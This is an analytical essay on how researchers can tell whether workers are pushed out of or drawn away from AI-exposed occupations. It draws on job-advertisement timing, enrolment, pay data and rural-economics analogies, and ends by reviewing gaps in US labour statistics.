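When fewer young people enter an occupation, the question is whether the missing entrants would have taken jobs there if employers had offered as many as before. If they would have, employers turned them away. Otherwise, they were either drawn to other work or discouraged by poor prospects. A student who chooses nursing because nurses' pay has risen is pulled, while one who avoids accounting because she expects firms to stop recruiting is pushed, even though no employer rejected her. Four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish these cases.

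| Evidence | If young people stayed away | If employers turned them away |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per vacancy | Fall | Rise |
| Pay in a first job | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Time from graduation to first job | Stays the same or shortens | Lengthens |
| Enrolment in relevant courses | Falls before hiring does | Holds up until students hear about weak hiring |

None of these studies counts applications, and the ratio is becoming harder to interpret. Candidates can use AI to send many more applications, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI also leads employers to advertise jobs they are less intent on filling.

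The number of young people looking for work is a rough substitute. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that more young graduates are looking for work, that their employment has not kept pace, and that weak hiring is a major cause. Young people who had chosen something better would not be looking for work. However, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* cites research by Fairlie and Wu that found no rise in recent graduates' unemployment through the summer of 2026. The paper itself found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, but its measure includes only people who have already held a job in the occupation, so it leaves out people who were never hired.

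The Economic Policy Institute also points out that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the monthly flows showed that entry into exposed occupations fell most among young people without degrees. Dominski, Boes and Lee trace the decline mostly to office support and customer service, with little of it in technical jobs. In farming, the most educated young people were the most likely to go elsewhere, whereas the entrants missing from exposed office work are mostly the least educated, who are less likely to have had better offers.

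Evidence on first-job pay also favours the view that employers turned people away. Firms short of young recruits would probably have raised starting pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and the real starting pay of young hires, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that exposed first jobs used to pay more than others and that about 70% of this advantage disappeared after November 2022. They used salaries that a model had estimated from job titles, employers and similar information, so this result is less reliable than one based on payroll data. If employers hired fewer people and kept only the strongest candidates, pay for recruits of the same ability could also have fallen by more than starting salaries show.

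Frank and colleagues also used millions of LinkedIn profiles to measure how long graduates took to find a first job. In the full sample, 2023 and 2024 graduates who entered highly exposed occupations took longer than their classmates, reversing the earlier pattern. But the data cover less time after graduation for recent graduates. When the researchers counted only first jobs that began within a year of graduation, 2023 graduates in exposed jobs still found work faster than their classmates, by about the same margin as before the pandemic.

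Neither version settles the question, because both measure how long the successful candidates waited. A graduate who applied for fifty analyst jobs and became a shop manager is counted as having a less exposed first job. The researchers' figures on who gets which jobs are more useful. Graduates from 2021 onwards took a smaller share of highly exposed jobs than earlier classes had, although researchers dispute how much of that is due to AI. These graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, and a whole generation is unlikely to have avoided such jobs by choice.

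A better test would start from everyone who might have entered the occupation. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, do this by grouping graduates by college major and following their employment, earnings and time to first job. A computer science graduate stays in the data whether she works as a programmer, has another job or has no job. According to Dominski, Boes and Lee, this research found sizeable falls in employment. Grouping by major leaves out people without degrees, who account for much of the shortfall.

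Enrolment is the strongest evidence against the idea that young people stayed away at first. Students who graduated in 2023 chose their subjects before ChatGPT existed, so they could not have avoided exposed fields because of it. Students did not abandon those fields afterwards either. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that enrolment in the most exposed group of degrees was 8% higher in the latest year than in 2017. Through 2024, graduates with these degrees were also about as likely as before to work in the occupations those degrees usually lead to.

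Students may be starting to move away from computer science. Enrolment in the subject fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025, while enrolment in engineering and business grew. In one poll, 16% of bachelor's students said they had changed their field of study because of AI, but the poll did not ask which way they had moved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports preliminary work by the Burning Glass Institute showing that computer science graduates' prospects had clearly worsened by 2025 but were still better than those of most other majors.

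Goldman Sachs economists think students may be responding faster than in past shifts because AI has received so much attention (Fortune (2026)). In a copy of their analysis published by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, they list engineering as a field with low risk of displacement, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag classify it as highly exposed. Whether a student who switches from computer science to engineering is avoiding AI therefore depends on the classification.

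First-year students who turned away from computer science in 2025 will mostly graduate around 2029. If few young people take computing jobs that year, it will be partly because employers are not hiring and partly because some students heard in 2025 that employers were not hiring and studied something else.

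## What came first, and moves made in anticipation

Students turned away from computer science after employers had cut their hiring. If the students had turned away first, computing firms would have run short of graduates, and the number of young programmers would have fallen in much the same way. Researchers can tell the two cases apart if they know the dates. For people who leave jobs they already hold, researchers can likewise check whether conditions changed first in the occupation they left or at their destination.

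### Two orders of events

| Stage | If workers are pushed | If workers are pulled |
|---|---|---|
| Before people leave | Pay, hours or job advertisements fall at the origin | Vacancies and pay rise at the destination |
| As they arrive | Employment grows at the destination although employers there had not been short of staff | Employers at the destination fill posts they had already advertised |
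| Afterwards, at the origin | Employers do not replace the leavers | Employers advertise for replacements, and pay holds or rises as workers become scarce |

Farm pay in India rose as workers left the land after 2004–05, as the right-hand column predicts.

The test needs measures that respond quickly. Suppose 30 people leave an occupation of 1,000 every month and employers hire 30 to replace them. In April employers halve their hiring, so the headcount falls by 15 a month, from 985 at the end of April to 940 at the end of July. If it normally varies by 50 in either direction, nobody can be confident of a decline until July, and an observer might then blame something that happened in June. Job advertisements, by contrast, would have halved in April. Annual figures are worse than monthly headcounts because they don't show whether a pay cut in March came before or after a hiring boom elsewhere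 in October.

Knowing which event came first does not prove that it caused the other, since an earlier event may have caused both. The rural evidence includes good examples of the test working and of this problem.

### When farming improved first

In much of Asia and Latin America, farming grew before the rural non-farm sector did. Haggblade and colleagues describe how the green revolution, the spread of high-yield seeds from the 1960s, set off rapid non-farm growth there. The non-farm sector generally did less well where farming stagnated, as in the poorer parts of Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa.

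They explain it by the links in the optimistic account of the sector, from freed labour to the extra spending by farm families. That spending can grow faster than income because families spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer (Engel's law). If a family earns 100 and spends 60 on food, it has 40 for everything else. If its income rises to 120 and food takes 55% of that, it has 54 left, so a 20% rise in income has raised its other spending by 35%.

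The first change therefore happened at the origin, where farm incomes rose. Yet the people who went to work in the new shops were mostly pulled, because shopkeepers had more customers before they hired more staff. A researcher who looked only at where the first change occurred, and not at whether it made farm work better or worse, would mistake this for push.

Governments built roads and other infrastructure to raise farm output, and Haggblade and colleagues note that the same investments helped non-farm businesses. If harvests improved in 1970 and shops multiplied in 1975, the seeds may have caused both, or a road built in 1968 may have. Looking at districts that got the road but not the seeds would help separate the two effects.

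Growth in the non-farm sector also hid losses within it. Plastic pails, iron vessels and corrugated roofing displaced village potters, basket makers and thatchers. A potter who became a shop assistant was pushed from one non-farm job into another while the sector was growing.

These links could work for AI too. If the tools raise accountants' incomes, restaurants near their offices will have more customers and advertise for staff. Spending on data centres, like farmers' spending on pumps, creates work for the firms that supply the new technology. A clerk who leaves for one of these jobs may be pulled by AI, even if AI is putting other clerks out of work.

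### Coffee prices and household businesses

Push is easiest to see when the first event comes from outside. The survey of six African countries could not show whether hunger led families to open shops or failing shops left them hungry. The evidence from coffee farmers is clearer, because no village can change the world price of coffee.

Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2021), in *Booms, Busts, and Household Enterprise*, followed the same households over several years in a part of Tanzania where most farmers grow coffee. When the world coffee price fell, farmers received less at the farm gate, sold less coffee and cut their household spending. Households responded to a slump by starting businesses. In the 2013 version of the study, the increase was 5 percentage points, or 22%, which implies a rise from roughly 23% of households to 28%.

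Farm incomes fell first, and business ownership then grew even though business had not improved. Better opportunities are an unlikely explanation, because a coffee slump also makes a household's neighbours poorer, so a new shop or food stall has a harder time finding customers.

When coffee prices were low, these households added a business while continuing to farm, and many ran it only temporarily. The price had no detectable effect on whether they grew coffee or how much land they used for it. Across four survey rounds, 12% of households had a business every time, 42% never had one, and 45% had one in only some rounds. Part of that switching reflects a general rise in business ownership, from 27% of households in the first round to 47% in the last.

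The order of events does not show how badly the families fared. Household surveys in 2003 in two other coffee regions, Kilimanjaro and Ruvuma, found that after coffee prices fell steeply, most growers were no worse off than neighbours who grew none, and that drought and illness had done more harm than the fall in prices.

Not everyone responds to a shock by finding other work. *Coffee boom, coffee bust, and smallholder response in Vietnam's central highlands* sorts farmers facing a price drop into four groups. Some changed nothing, some bought fewer inputs such as fertiliser, some changed their mix of crops, and some took off-farm work or borrowed. A study of only the people who left coffee would have missed most of these reactions, just as a study of former translators would miss a translator who keeps working at half her old rate.

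### Soy, maize and where the workers went

*Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Paula Bustos, Bruno Caprettini and Jacopo Ponticelli, 2016) uses evidence from Brazil to show that the same kind of change at the origin, better farming methods, can either release workers or keep them.

Brazil legalised genetically engineered soy in 2003. The plants survive a herbicide that kills weeds, so farmers can spray their fields and skip much of the ploughing and weeding. Soy therefore needs fewer workers per hectare. Over the same period, more farmers began to plant a second crop of maize each year on land they had already harvested once, which takes more labour.

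Farmers choose which methods to adopt, and those who choose new ones may live in places that are changing for other reasons. The three economists avoided this problem by using soil and climate to predict how much each method could raise yields in each municipality. They then compared how municipalities changed between the 2000 and 2010 censuses. Where the land suited the new soy, farming needed fewer workers, industrial employment grew faster and industrial pay grew more slowly. Where the land suited the second maize crop, farming kept its workers and industry grew more slowly.

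The soy result closely fits the order expected when workers are pushed out. Farms changed first, workers left, and factories absorbed them without having to offer higher pay. The result also qualifies the idea that better farming draws people into agriculture in a country that can export the surplus. Brazilian farmers could sell all the soy they grew on the world market, but suitable land was limited, and because each hectare took fewer workers, farms needed fewer people whatever the price of soy.

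A later study, *Industrialization without Innovation* (2019), by Bustos, Ponticelli and two colleagues, found that the people leaving farming mostly had little schooling and moved into low-skill manufacturing. Those industries grew relative to the ones that do most of the research, and manufacturing productivity suffered. A region could therefore gain factory jobs but lose some of its prospects for later growth.

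Office workers displaced by AI would have more schooling than Brazil's farm labourers, so they might not have the same effect, but the order of events can be the same. An AI tool that lets one clerk do the work of two resembles the soy. A tool that makes a new service affordable, such as legal advice for people who never used to hire a lawyer, resembles the second maize crop and would keep paralegals in their occupation. Asking only whether AI raised output in an occupation would not distinguish the two tools.

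### Job advertisements before ChatGPT

The argument over young workers in AI-exposed occupations centres on when their losses began. The ADP payroll study dates them from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the trouble began more than six months earlier. Both work for Google, which sells AI and would benefit from a reassuring answer, but they give enough detail for others to check their evidence.

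The analysis covers more than 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data firm Lightcast, and uses the same exposure scores as the payroll study. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment would have fallen later, as in the example of the 1,000 workers, because people kept leaving and employers stopped replacing them.

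They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Almost half of the drop in young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only let other companies build ChatGPT into their software since March of that year, and it didn't launch a version with business-grade privacy until August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of American firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

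Employers can cut hiring based on a forecast of what AI will do, although part of that argument assumes they must install it first. Most of the executives in the survey that Built In describes said they had acted on a forecast. A manager who tried ChatGPT in January 2023 could have left a junior post empty in February without buying anything. Such forecasts could explain an early reaction in 2023, but not a drop in the spring of 2022, when hardly anyone outside the industry expected a chatbot to do office work.

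Other researchers have found the same early start. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared advertisements in more and less exposed occupations, again with Lightcast data. Its method amounts to calculating, for each quarter,

**gap = change in exposed advertisements since mid-2022 − change in other advertisements since mid-2022**

The gap is set to zero in the third quarter of 2022. Suppose that at the start of that year, advertisements had been 20% higher than in the third quarter for exposed occupations and 5% higher for others. The gap would have been 15 points, and the exposed occupations would have lost those points relative to the others before ChatGPT existed. The economists did find that the exposed occupations' decline began before the release, and they saw little sign of a separate fall caused by AI afterwards.

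Frank and colleagues found a similar date using monthly unemployment insurance records. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. The other two studies got their job advertisements from the same supplier and could share its errors, so this third result adds more than another count of advertisements would.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and AI

Something other than generative AI must have started the decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute it to rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of increases in four decades in March 2022, the month advertisements for exposed occupations started to peak. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and those industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations but less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.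 Advertisements for exposed occupations had also fallen further than others in early 2020, when AI could not have been the reason.

The other main possible cause is the hiring boom that came just before. Ron Hetrick, an economist at Lightcast, told Quartz (2026) that the job markets of 2021 and 2022 were an outlier. He said companies had hired too many people and easy money had pushed pay for some office jobs above the going rate. If he is right, the fall in 2022 was partly a return to normal, and how much an occupation has worsened depends on whether the comparison starts in 2019 or 2022.

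Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied to the first explanation. They found that employment in occupations more exposed to AI responds less to interest rates on average, based on estimates for each occupation. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half, and in both halves young workers' employment fell further than average in the most exposed jobs. They acknowledge that the sensitivity estimates cover broad groups of occupations and do not separate young workers from older ones.

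Both sides may be right about what they measured. A bank can stop advertising for analysts within a week and keep every analyst it has, whereas a builder who cannot finance a project has to lay people off. So advertisements for exposed jobs could react strongly to interest rates even though employment in those jobs reacts weakly. Young workers would still suffer, since they depend on new vacancies.

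When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm, the gap became noticeable only in 2024. They accepted that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. A 2024 start fits AI as the cause better than a 2022 start, because the models had become much more capable by then and companies had had time to adopt them. SIEPR calls the early timing somewhat surprising for the same reason. But the within-firm estimates weakened when the researchers improved their data in 2026, so the 2024 date is less certain than it appeared in February.

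The Federal Reserve started to lower interest rates in September 2024, but by mid-2026 the gap between exposed and other occupations had grown. If high rates had been the whole cause, the gap should have stopped growing after a while and eventually closed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the pattern intensified in the nine months after the payroll study first appeared, and that it remains after adjusting for interest rates and remote work and excluding technology firms. In Texas, the Dallas Fed followed a fixed set of firms and scored each one's exposure by the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT. The more exposed firms had cut their advertisements by 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8% to 9% by early 2026. Because the set of firms is fixed, the fall cannot come from exposed firms closing or from new firms that need fewer people.

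Rates remained well above their 2021 level after the first cuts, and hiring can take years to recover, so the rate explanation remains plausible. Fortune (2026) reports that some economists still see only a market in which employers neither hire nor fire much. Most likely, interest rates and the end of the hiring boom started the decline, and AI has added to it since about 2024, though the size of AI's share is still unknown. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel, which weakens the case that AI is replacing juniors in particular.

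The accounts differ on what pushed young workers out of exposed occupations, but in all of them job advertisements fell before employment did. If better jobs had been drawing people away, employers in those occupations would have advertised more to replace the workers they were losing.

### Leaving before anything happens

Some workers leave in anticipation of what AI will do to their occupations. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts The Guardian's early November 2026 interviews with Americans who had given up established office careers because they expected AI to hollow them out. A software engineer with a decade of experience joined the police, though nobody had threatened his job. Another interviewee left public relations after nearly ten years to take a master's degree in comparative literature. An advertising producer left to act and now works as a barista.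 The Guardian presented these as individual stories and did not claim that they amounted to an exodus.

The order test fails for an engineer like this one. His pay and hours had not fallen when he resigned, and his employer may still have been advertising for engineers. The push order requires some decline at the origin before the worker leaves, and the records contain none. If enough engineers did the same, their employers would struggle to replace them and might raise pay, as happens at the origin in the pull order. An engineer who retrained as an electrician in 2026 would look even more like a case of pull, because electricians' pay was rising quickly at the time.

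His choice can be reasonable despite the pay cut. Suppose the engineering job pays 100 a year and he has ten years left to work. If he loses it, he expects to earn 60 a year from then on. The police would pay 85 a year throughout. He thinks his job has the same chance of disappearing at the start of each year.

| Yearly chance of losing the job | Expected pay over ten years if he stays | If he leaves now |
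|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 5% | 905 | 850 |
| 10% | 834 | 850 |

The worker is better off leaving once his chance of losing the job is above about 9% a year. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the average worker put the chance of losing their job over two years at 20%, or just over 10% a year. A worker who believed this would leave a well-paid job for one that pays 15% less, even if the first job were in fact secure.

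Managers expect much smaller cuts than workers do. SmarterArticles cites an Atlanta Fed working paper based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm in the previous three years, and on average they expected it to reduce headcount by 0.7%. That average covers all kinds of jobs, and the risk to a programmer may be higher. Still, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% more software developers in 2035 than in 2025. If the executives and the bureau are right, the engineer gave up 15 a year to protect against something unlikely.

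Few of the people in these reports were acting on fear alone. The engineer also told The Guardian that AI had taken much of the thinking and the fun out of coding, which had already made his job worse in a way that pay records would not show. The woman in public relations described burnout and said software had already begun to take over routine tasks such as emailing journalists. A Canadian graphic designer who left in 2023 to become a personal trainer told The Globe and Mail that AI was already devaluing what he had offered clients. A Toronto marketing specialist who called his old field dead had co-founded a firm that installs windows and glass doors, and he may simply have seen a good business opportunity.

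Other reports mix the same motives. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people leaving offices for teaching, health care and the trades, and warns that the new careers also have drawbacks. *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues* (Hale, 2026) covers skilled staff whose colleagues left after AI had changed their work "beyond recognition". Those colleagues were responding to a change that had already happened, so the order test would work for them if someone had recorded it.

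Nobody knows how many people leave in anticipation of AI. In a late 2025 survey by the job site FlexJobs, more than 60% of over 3,000 office professionals said they would consider a skilled trade for stability, but many of them may never make the move. Early leavers do not show up clearly in the monthly flows between occupations, or in Sanzenbacher's figures for older workers, some of whom may retire to avoid AI.

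### Before and after a bad harvest

Rural economists have faced this problem when studying families that farm where rain is unreliable. They distinguish what a household does beforehand to reduce its risk from what it does afterwards to cope. Both are among the six influences on diversification that Ellis examined.

Two invented families live in a dry district where the harvest fails one year in four. Both send a daughter to work in town because the rain is unreliable, but the first sends her every year and the second only after a failed harvest. A researcher with data from a single good year would see the first daughter leave a family with a healthy crop and a steady income, and would say the town had attracted her. If the data came from a drought year, the second daughter would leave too, and the researcher would say the drought had driven her out.

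The coffee study measures what changes when the price changes, so it would detect the second kind of family but miss the first, which runs a stall in good years and bad. To find the first kind, a researcher has to compare places that differ in risk. If, even in good years, families in districts with erratic rain send more people to town than similar families in districts with dependable rain, the difference is a fair estimate of how many leave in anticipation.

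The same comparison would work for AI. Suppose two occupations have similar pay and steady vacancies, their workers differ mainly in how much they fear AI, and 10 in 100 people leave each occupation in a normal year. If 13 in 100 now leave the occupation where fear is common and 10 in 100 still leave the other, about three in 100 are leaving early. The researcher would need to measure fear before people leave, because those who have left may exaggerate it to justify their decision.

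Workers who move early give something up but face less competition for work. The family that always keeps someone in town loses her help at harvest in good years, just as the engineer gives up 15 a year. But she finds work while few others are looking. After a drought, the whole district looks for work at once and wages in town fall. Similarly, an engineer who applies for an electrician's apprenticeship in 2026 avoids competing with all the engineers who would apply after a wave of layoffs.

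The engineer has more to lose from being wrong than a daughter who can come home for the next harvest, because five years away from programming would leave his skills out of date. Students can also lose out by avoiding a field. Using university syllabuses, Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills still had higher first-job pay and shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release.

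Early moves are easier for people with savings. Office workers who are just as worried but have less money will stay until they are laid off, and will be counted as layoffs. A count of early leavers would therefore understate how many people are worried, and would describe mostly the better-off.

### How to class an early move

A job's terms include its security and prospects, so a worker who leaves because the job's future looks worse has been pushed, even if the pay hasn't changed. The police had not improved their offer, and the engineer would have stayed if his prospects had looked as they did in 2021, so he was pushed.

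Researchers should still count such moves separately from those that follow a real loss, because the evidence for them is different and the workers need different help. A laid-off clerk needs income and retraining, while a worker about to resign over a false forecast may need better information.

| On the day the worker left | How to class the move |
|---|---|
| Pay, hours, security or the work itself had already worsened, and the worker would otherwise have stayed | Push |
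| Nothing had worsened yet, but the worker expected it to and would otherwise have stayed | Anticipatory push |
| Nothing had worsened, and the worker left because the new job had improved | Pull |
| Nothing had changed in either job | Ordinary turnover |

The date that matters for an anticipatory push is when the worker's expectations changed. Nobody records that date, so researchers have to get it from interviews or from surveys that ask the same people every year how safe they think their jobs are. The order test then works again, because workers' fear should rise before they leave, whether or not their old occupation later declines.

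The engineer's move was an anticipatory push whether or not his fear was justified. Researchers can find out whether it was justified only by following similar colleagues who stayed. If engineers of the same age and seniority at the same firm still have their jobs five years later, with normal raises, his loss came from a mistaken forecast and should not be counted among the jobs AI has taken over. If half of them have lost their jobs, he left in time and may be better off than they are.

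The move can also count as distress-driven, since he earns less than he did before his prospects worsened. That label needs more care here than for a layoff, because he accepted lower pay partly in exchange for security, which has a value of its own. By his own estimate of the risk, moving left him better off.

Early exits could also give a firm more reason to buy AI tools, for example if engineers resign faster than it can replace them. If the firm then bought the tools, its records would show the exits coming first, and a researcher could conclude that it had turned to AI because its workers had found something better.

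## Which indicators to track and how to read them together

The test of dates fails for the engineer who joined the police, because nothing had changed at his old firm when he left. But his pay record would still show that he took a pay cut, and an interviewer could ask him why. Several indicators read together are more reliable than any one of them, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

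The table lists ten indicators, with the best American source for each. Among these sources, the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program (LEHD) uses the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance to follow workers from one employer to the next. Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) is a yearly survey of employers on how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. The National Labor Exchange (NLx) gathers online job postings every day. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes how often each of these three sources appears and what it leaves out.

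| Indicator | US source | How often | If workers are pushed | If workers are pulled | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movers' own pay, against pay before the old job changed | LEHD | Quarterly, 4 to 6 months late | Falls | Rises | A baseline taken after a pay cut; pay given up for better hours |
| Pay at the destination | OEWS | Yearly, about 6 months late | Falls or lags | Rises | Strong demand that hides a push; low-paid newcomers |
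| Quits and layoffs per 100 workers | JOLTS | Monthly | More layoffs | More quits | Quits ahead of a closure; weak hiring that stops people quitting |
| Share of leavers going straight into a job | Household survey | Monthly | Low | High | Advance notice; people who must take the first job they find |
| Time spent unemployed | Household survey; displaced-worker survey | Monthly; every two years | Long | Short or none | Savings that pay for a longer search; a weak economy |
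| Exits from the labour force | Household survey | Monthly | Rise | Little change | An ageing workforce; people who can suddenly afford to retire |
| Hiring of new entrants | ADP records; household survey | Irregular; monthly | Falls, with many applicants | Falls, with vacancies unfilled | Fewer students in the field; the mix of firms in the records |
| AI exposure of the new job | Household survey plus exposure scores | Monthly | Often as high as before | Depends on where demand grows | Miscoded occupations; scores that disagree |
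| Job postings at both ends | NLx; private firms such as Lightcast | Daily | Fall first at the origin | Rise first at the destination | Advertisements that employers don't mean to fill |
| Stated reasons | Displaced-worker survey; announced job cuts | Every two years; monthly | Lost position, worse terms | Better offer | Memory, pride and public relations |

It would be a mistake to count how many of the ten indicators suggest workers were pushed out and how many suggest they were drawn away. One layoff can raise the layoff rate, lengthen the average spell of unemployment and lower the share of people going straight into a job, so a tally would count it three times. Job postings and a worker's own pay come from separate records, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. Every indicator also needs a comparison with ordinary years and with occupations that AI has barely affected, since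 layoffs rise almost everywhere in a recession.

The new job's exposure to AI is the weakest indicator of why someone moved. It is more useful for judging whether the worker could be pushed out again, as may happen to a clerk who leaves one exposed job for another. Researchers can now get exposure scores from an official source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

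### Three invented occupations

Suppose three occupations each employ 100,000 people, and each shrinks by 10,000 in a year because 10,000 more workers than usual leave while hiring stays at its usual level. The counts below cover only those extra leavers. Pay is compared with what the same people earned before their old jobs changed, and both pay figures are adjusted for general wage growth.

| | Auditors | Claims clerks | Technical writers |
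|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight into another job | 8,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Became unemployed first | 1,200 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Left the labour force | 800 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Movers' own pay | +7% | −12% | +2% |
| Pay in the jobs they entered | +3% | −2% | 0% |
| Job postings for the old occupation | +10% | −30% | −20% |
| Estimated share pushed out | 8% to 30% | 85% to 100% | 38% to 70% |

The auditors seem to have been drawn away by better jobs. Most had a job to go to, they earn more, pay rose where they went, and their old employers are advertising for replacements. Nearly every indicator suggests that the claims clerks were pushed out. The technical writers are harder to classify. Most went straight into new jobs and their average pay rose slightly, but employers cut advertisements for their old job by a fifth.

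The ranges in the last row come from applying the earlier formula for estimating the pushed share from routes out to the share of leavers who went straight into a job. In the example that introduced the formula, 32% of pushed workers and 90% of pulled workers did so. The true rates are unknown, so suppose that interviews put the first between 20% and 45% and the second between 85% and 95%. Among the technical writers, 60% of leavers went straight into a job, so the lowest estimate of the pushed share is (85 − 60) ÷ (85 − 20), or 38%, and the highest is (95 − 60) ÷ (95 − 45), or 70%. For the claims clerks, the highest estimate is above 100%, which means only that fewer than 45% of the pushed clerks can have gone straight into a job.

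Researchers should publish the range, 32% to 90%, and the assumption that affects it most, which here is how many pushed workers find a job before they leave. Publishing only 52% would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

The range still does not show how many moves were distress-driven, since a pushed worker may end up better off. Suppose 8,000 of the technical writers have jobs a year later, with 60% of them earning 10% more and 40% earning 10% less. The average change is a 2% gain, but 3,200 people have taken a pay cut. Another 500 are still unemployed. The total who are worse off is between 3,700 and 5,200, or 37% to 52% of leavers, depending on how many of the 1,500 who left the labour force are counted as worse off.

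If 38% of the technical writers were pushed and 37% are worse off, the two groups might not overlap at all. If 70% were pushed and 52% are worse off, everyone who is worse off could have been pushed. The distress-driven share, meaning those who were both pushed and worse off, could therefore be anywhere from zero to 52%. Narrowing that range would require data on both the cause and the outcome for each person. The share for claims clerks is less uncertain, because if at least 85% were pushed and 80% are worse off, at least 65% must be both.

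### Where the American data fall short

No American source has the data to fill in that table for a real occupation. JOLTS, LEHD and the monthly payroll survey record industries but not occupations. If a bookkeeper leaves a hospital to keep books for a builder, LEHD shows a move from health care to construction, but it shows no move if she retrains as a nurse at the same hospital.

The household survey records occupations, but its sample is too small for most of them. About 163 million Americans have jobs, so if the survey's 60,000 households contain roughly one worker each, every worker interviewed stands for about 2,700. An occupation of 100,000 would have around 37 people in the sample, and chance alone could move that number by 12 in either direction. If the occupation lost 10,000 workers, the sample would lose three or four. Interviewers would meet about one departing worker every three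 months. The survey's response rate is also falling. *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) sets out the Bureau of Labor Statistics' plans to improve it, and work on letting people answer online is under way.

Other sources arrive late. The displaced-worker survey goes out every other January, so on the present schedule someone who lost a job in February 2026 will not be asked about it until January 2028. Freelancers are missing from both OEWS and the wage records behind LEHD. Tax filings include them, but Beech says researchers must wait one to two years to use those, so a translator who lost their clients in 2026 might not show up in usable data until 2028.

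Most pay sources also omit hours, so a cut in hourly pay looks the same as a shorter week. Job postings data appear quickly but are unreliable. Beech cites an analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings in 2024 were "ghost jobs" that employers never intended to fill. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, but nobody has linked the answers to the bureau's records of what happened to those businesses' workers. Brookings warns of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. In this field, that means employees of large firms get more attention than freelancers and people who were never hired.

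### How much displacement the studies could have missed

Most studies comparing occupations by AI exposure have found no clear fall in employment in the more exposed ones. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI*, asked how large a fall such studies could have missed.

Meng and Chen started with surveys that put AI use at 4.1% to 6.3% of American working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. Workers said AI saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour they used it. Meng and Chen's benchmark assumes that employers turn every hour saved into job cuts. An occupation whose workers used AI for 10% of their hours would then employ about 3.5% fewer people.

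They next re-estimated two earlier comparisons with household survey data, one by the Budget Lab at Yale and one by the economist Bharat Chandar, and ran a third across 686 occupations in OEWS. The figures below are roughly the percentage fall in employment for each 1% of working hours spent with AI. A negative figure means exposed occupations did slightly better than others.

| Comparison | Best estimate | Largest fall the data allow | Fall if all saved time became job cuts |
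|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, to early 2026 | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, to early 2025 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| OEWS, May 2022 to May 2025 | 0.17 | 0.54 to 0.63 | 0.35 |

In all three cases, the data are compatible with a fall larger than the benchmark, so employers could have turned every hour saved into lost jobs. The data are also compatible with AI having added jobs. In the Budget Lab comparison, an occupation using AI for 10% of its hours could have shrunk by 4% or grown by 6% relative to occupations that don't use it.

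The first comparison comes close to ruling out the benchmark. In one variation, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, the upper limit is 0.38. An earlier run of that variation with 499 simulations excluded the benchmark, but the exclusion disappeared when Meng and Chen used almost two million.

The calculation assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, and that employment responds the same way everywhere. Meng and Chen checked the first assumption across 22 broad groups of occupations and found that use rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as assumed. Their check is too coarse to be conclusive, and they made several of their choices after seeing the results. But if the finding is right, exposed and unexposed workers use AI in more similar amounts than the method assumes, and the studies rule out even less.

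I would not read this as evidence of hidden displacement, since two of the three best estimates point slightly the other way. But finding no effect is still far from showing that there is none. The uncertainty should shrink as AI use grows, because the same margin of error will be spread over more hours of use. If use doubled and the employment figures stayed the same, the largest fall in employment per hour of AI use that is consistent with the data would halve.

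Meng and Chen ask for figures on AI hours by occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) partly supply these in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using a national survey that links AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. They found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use AI. Two accountants with the same exposure score may therefore differ greatly in how much AI has changed their work.

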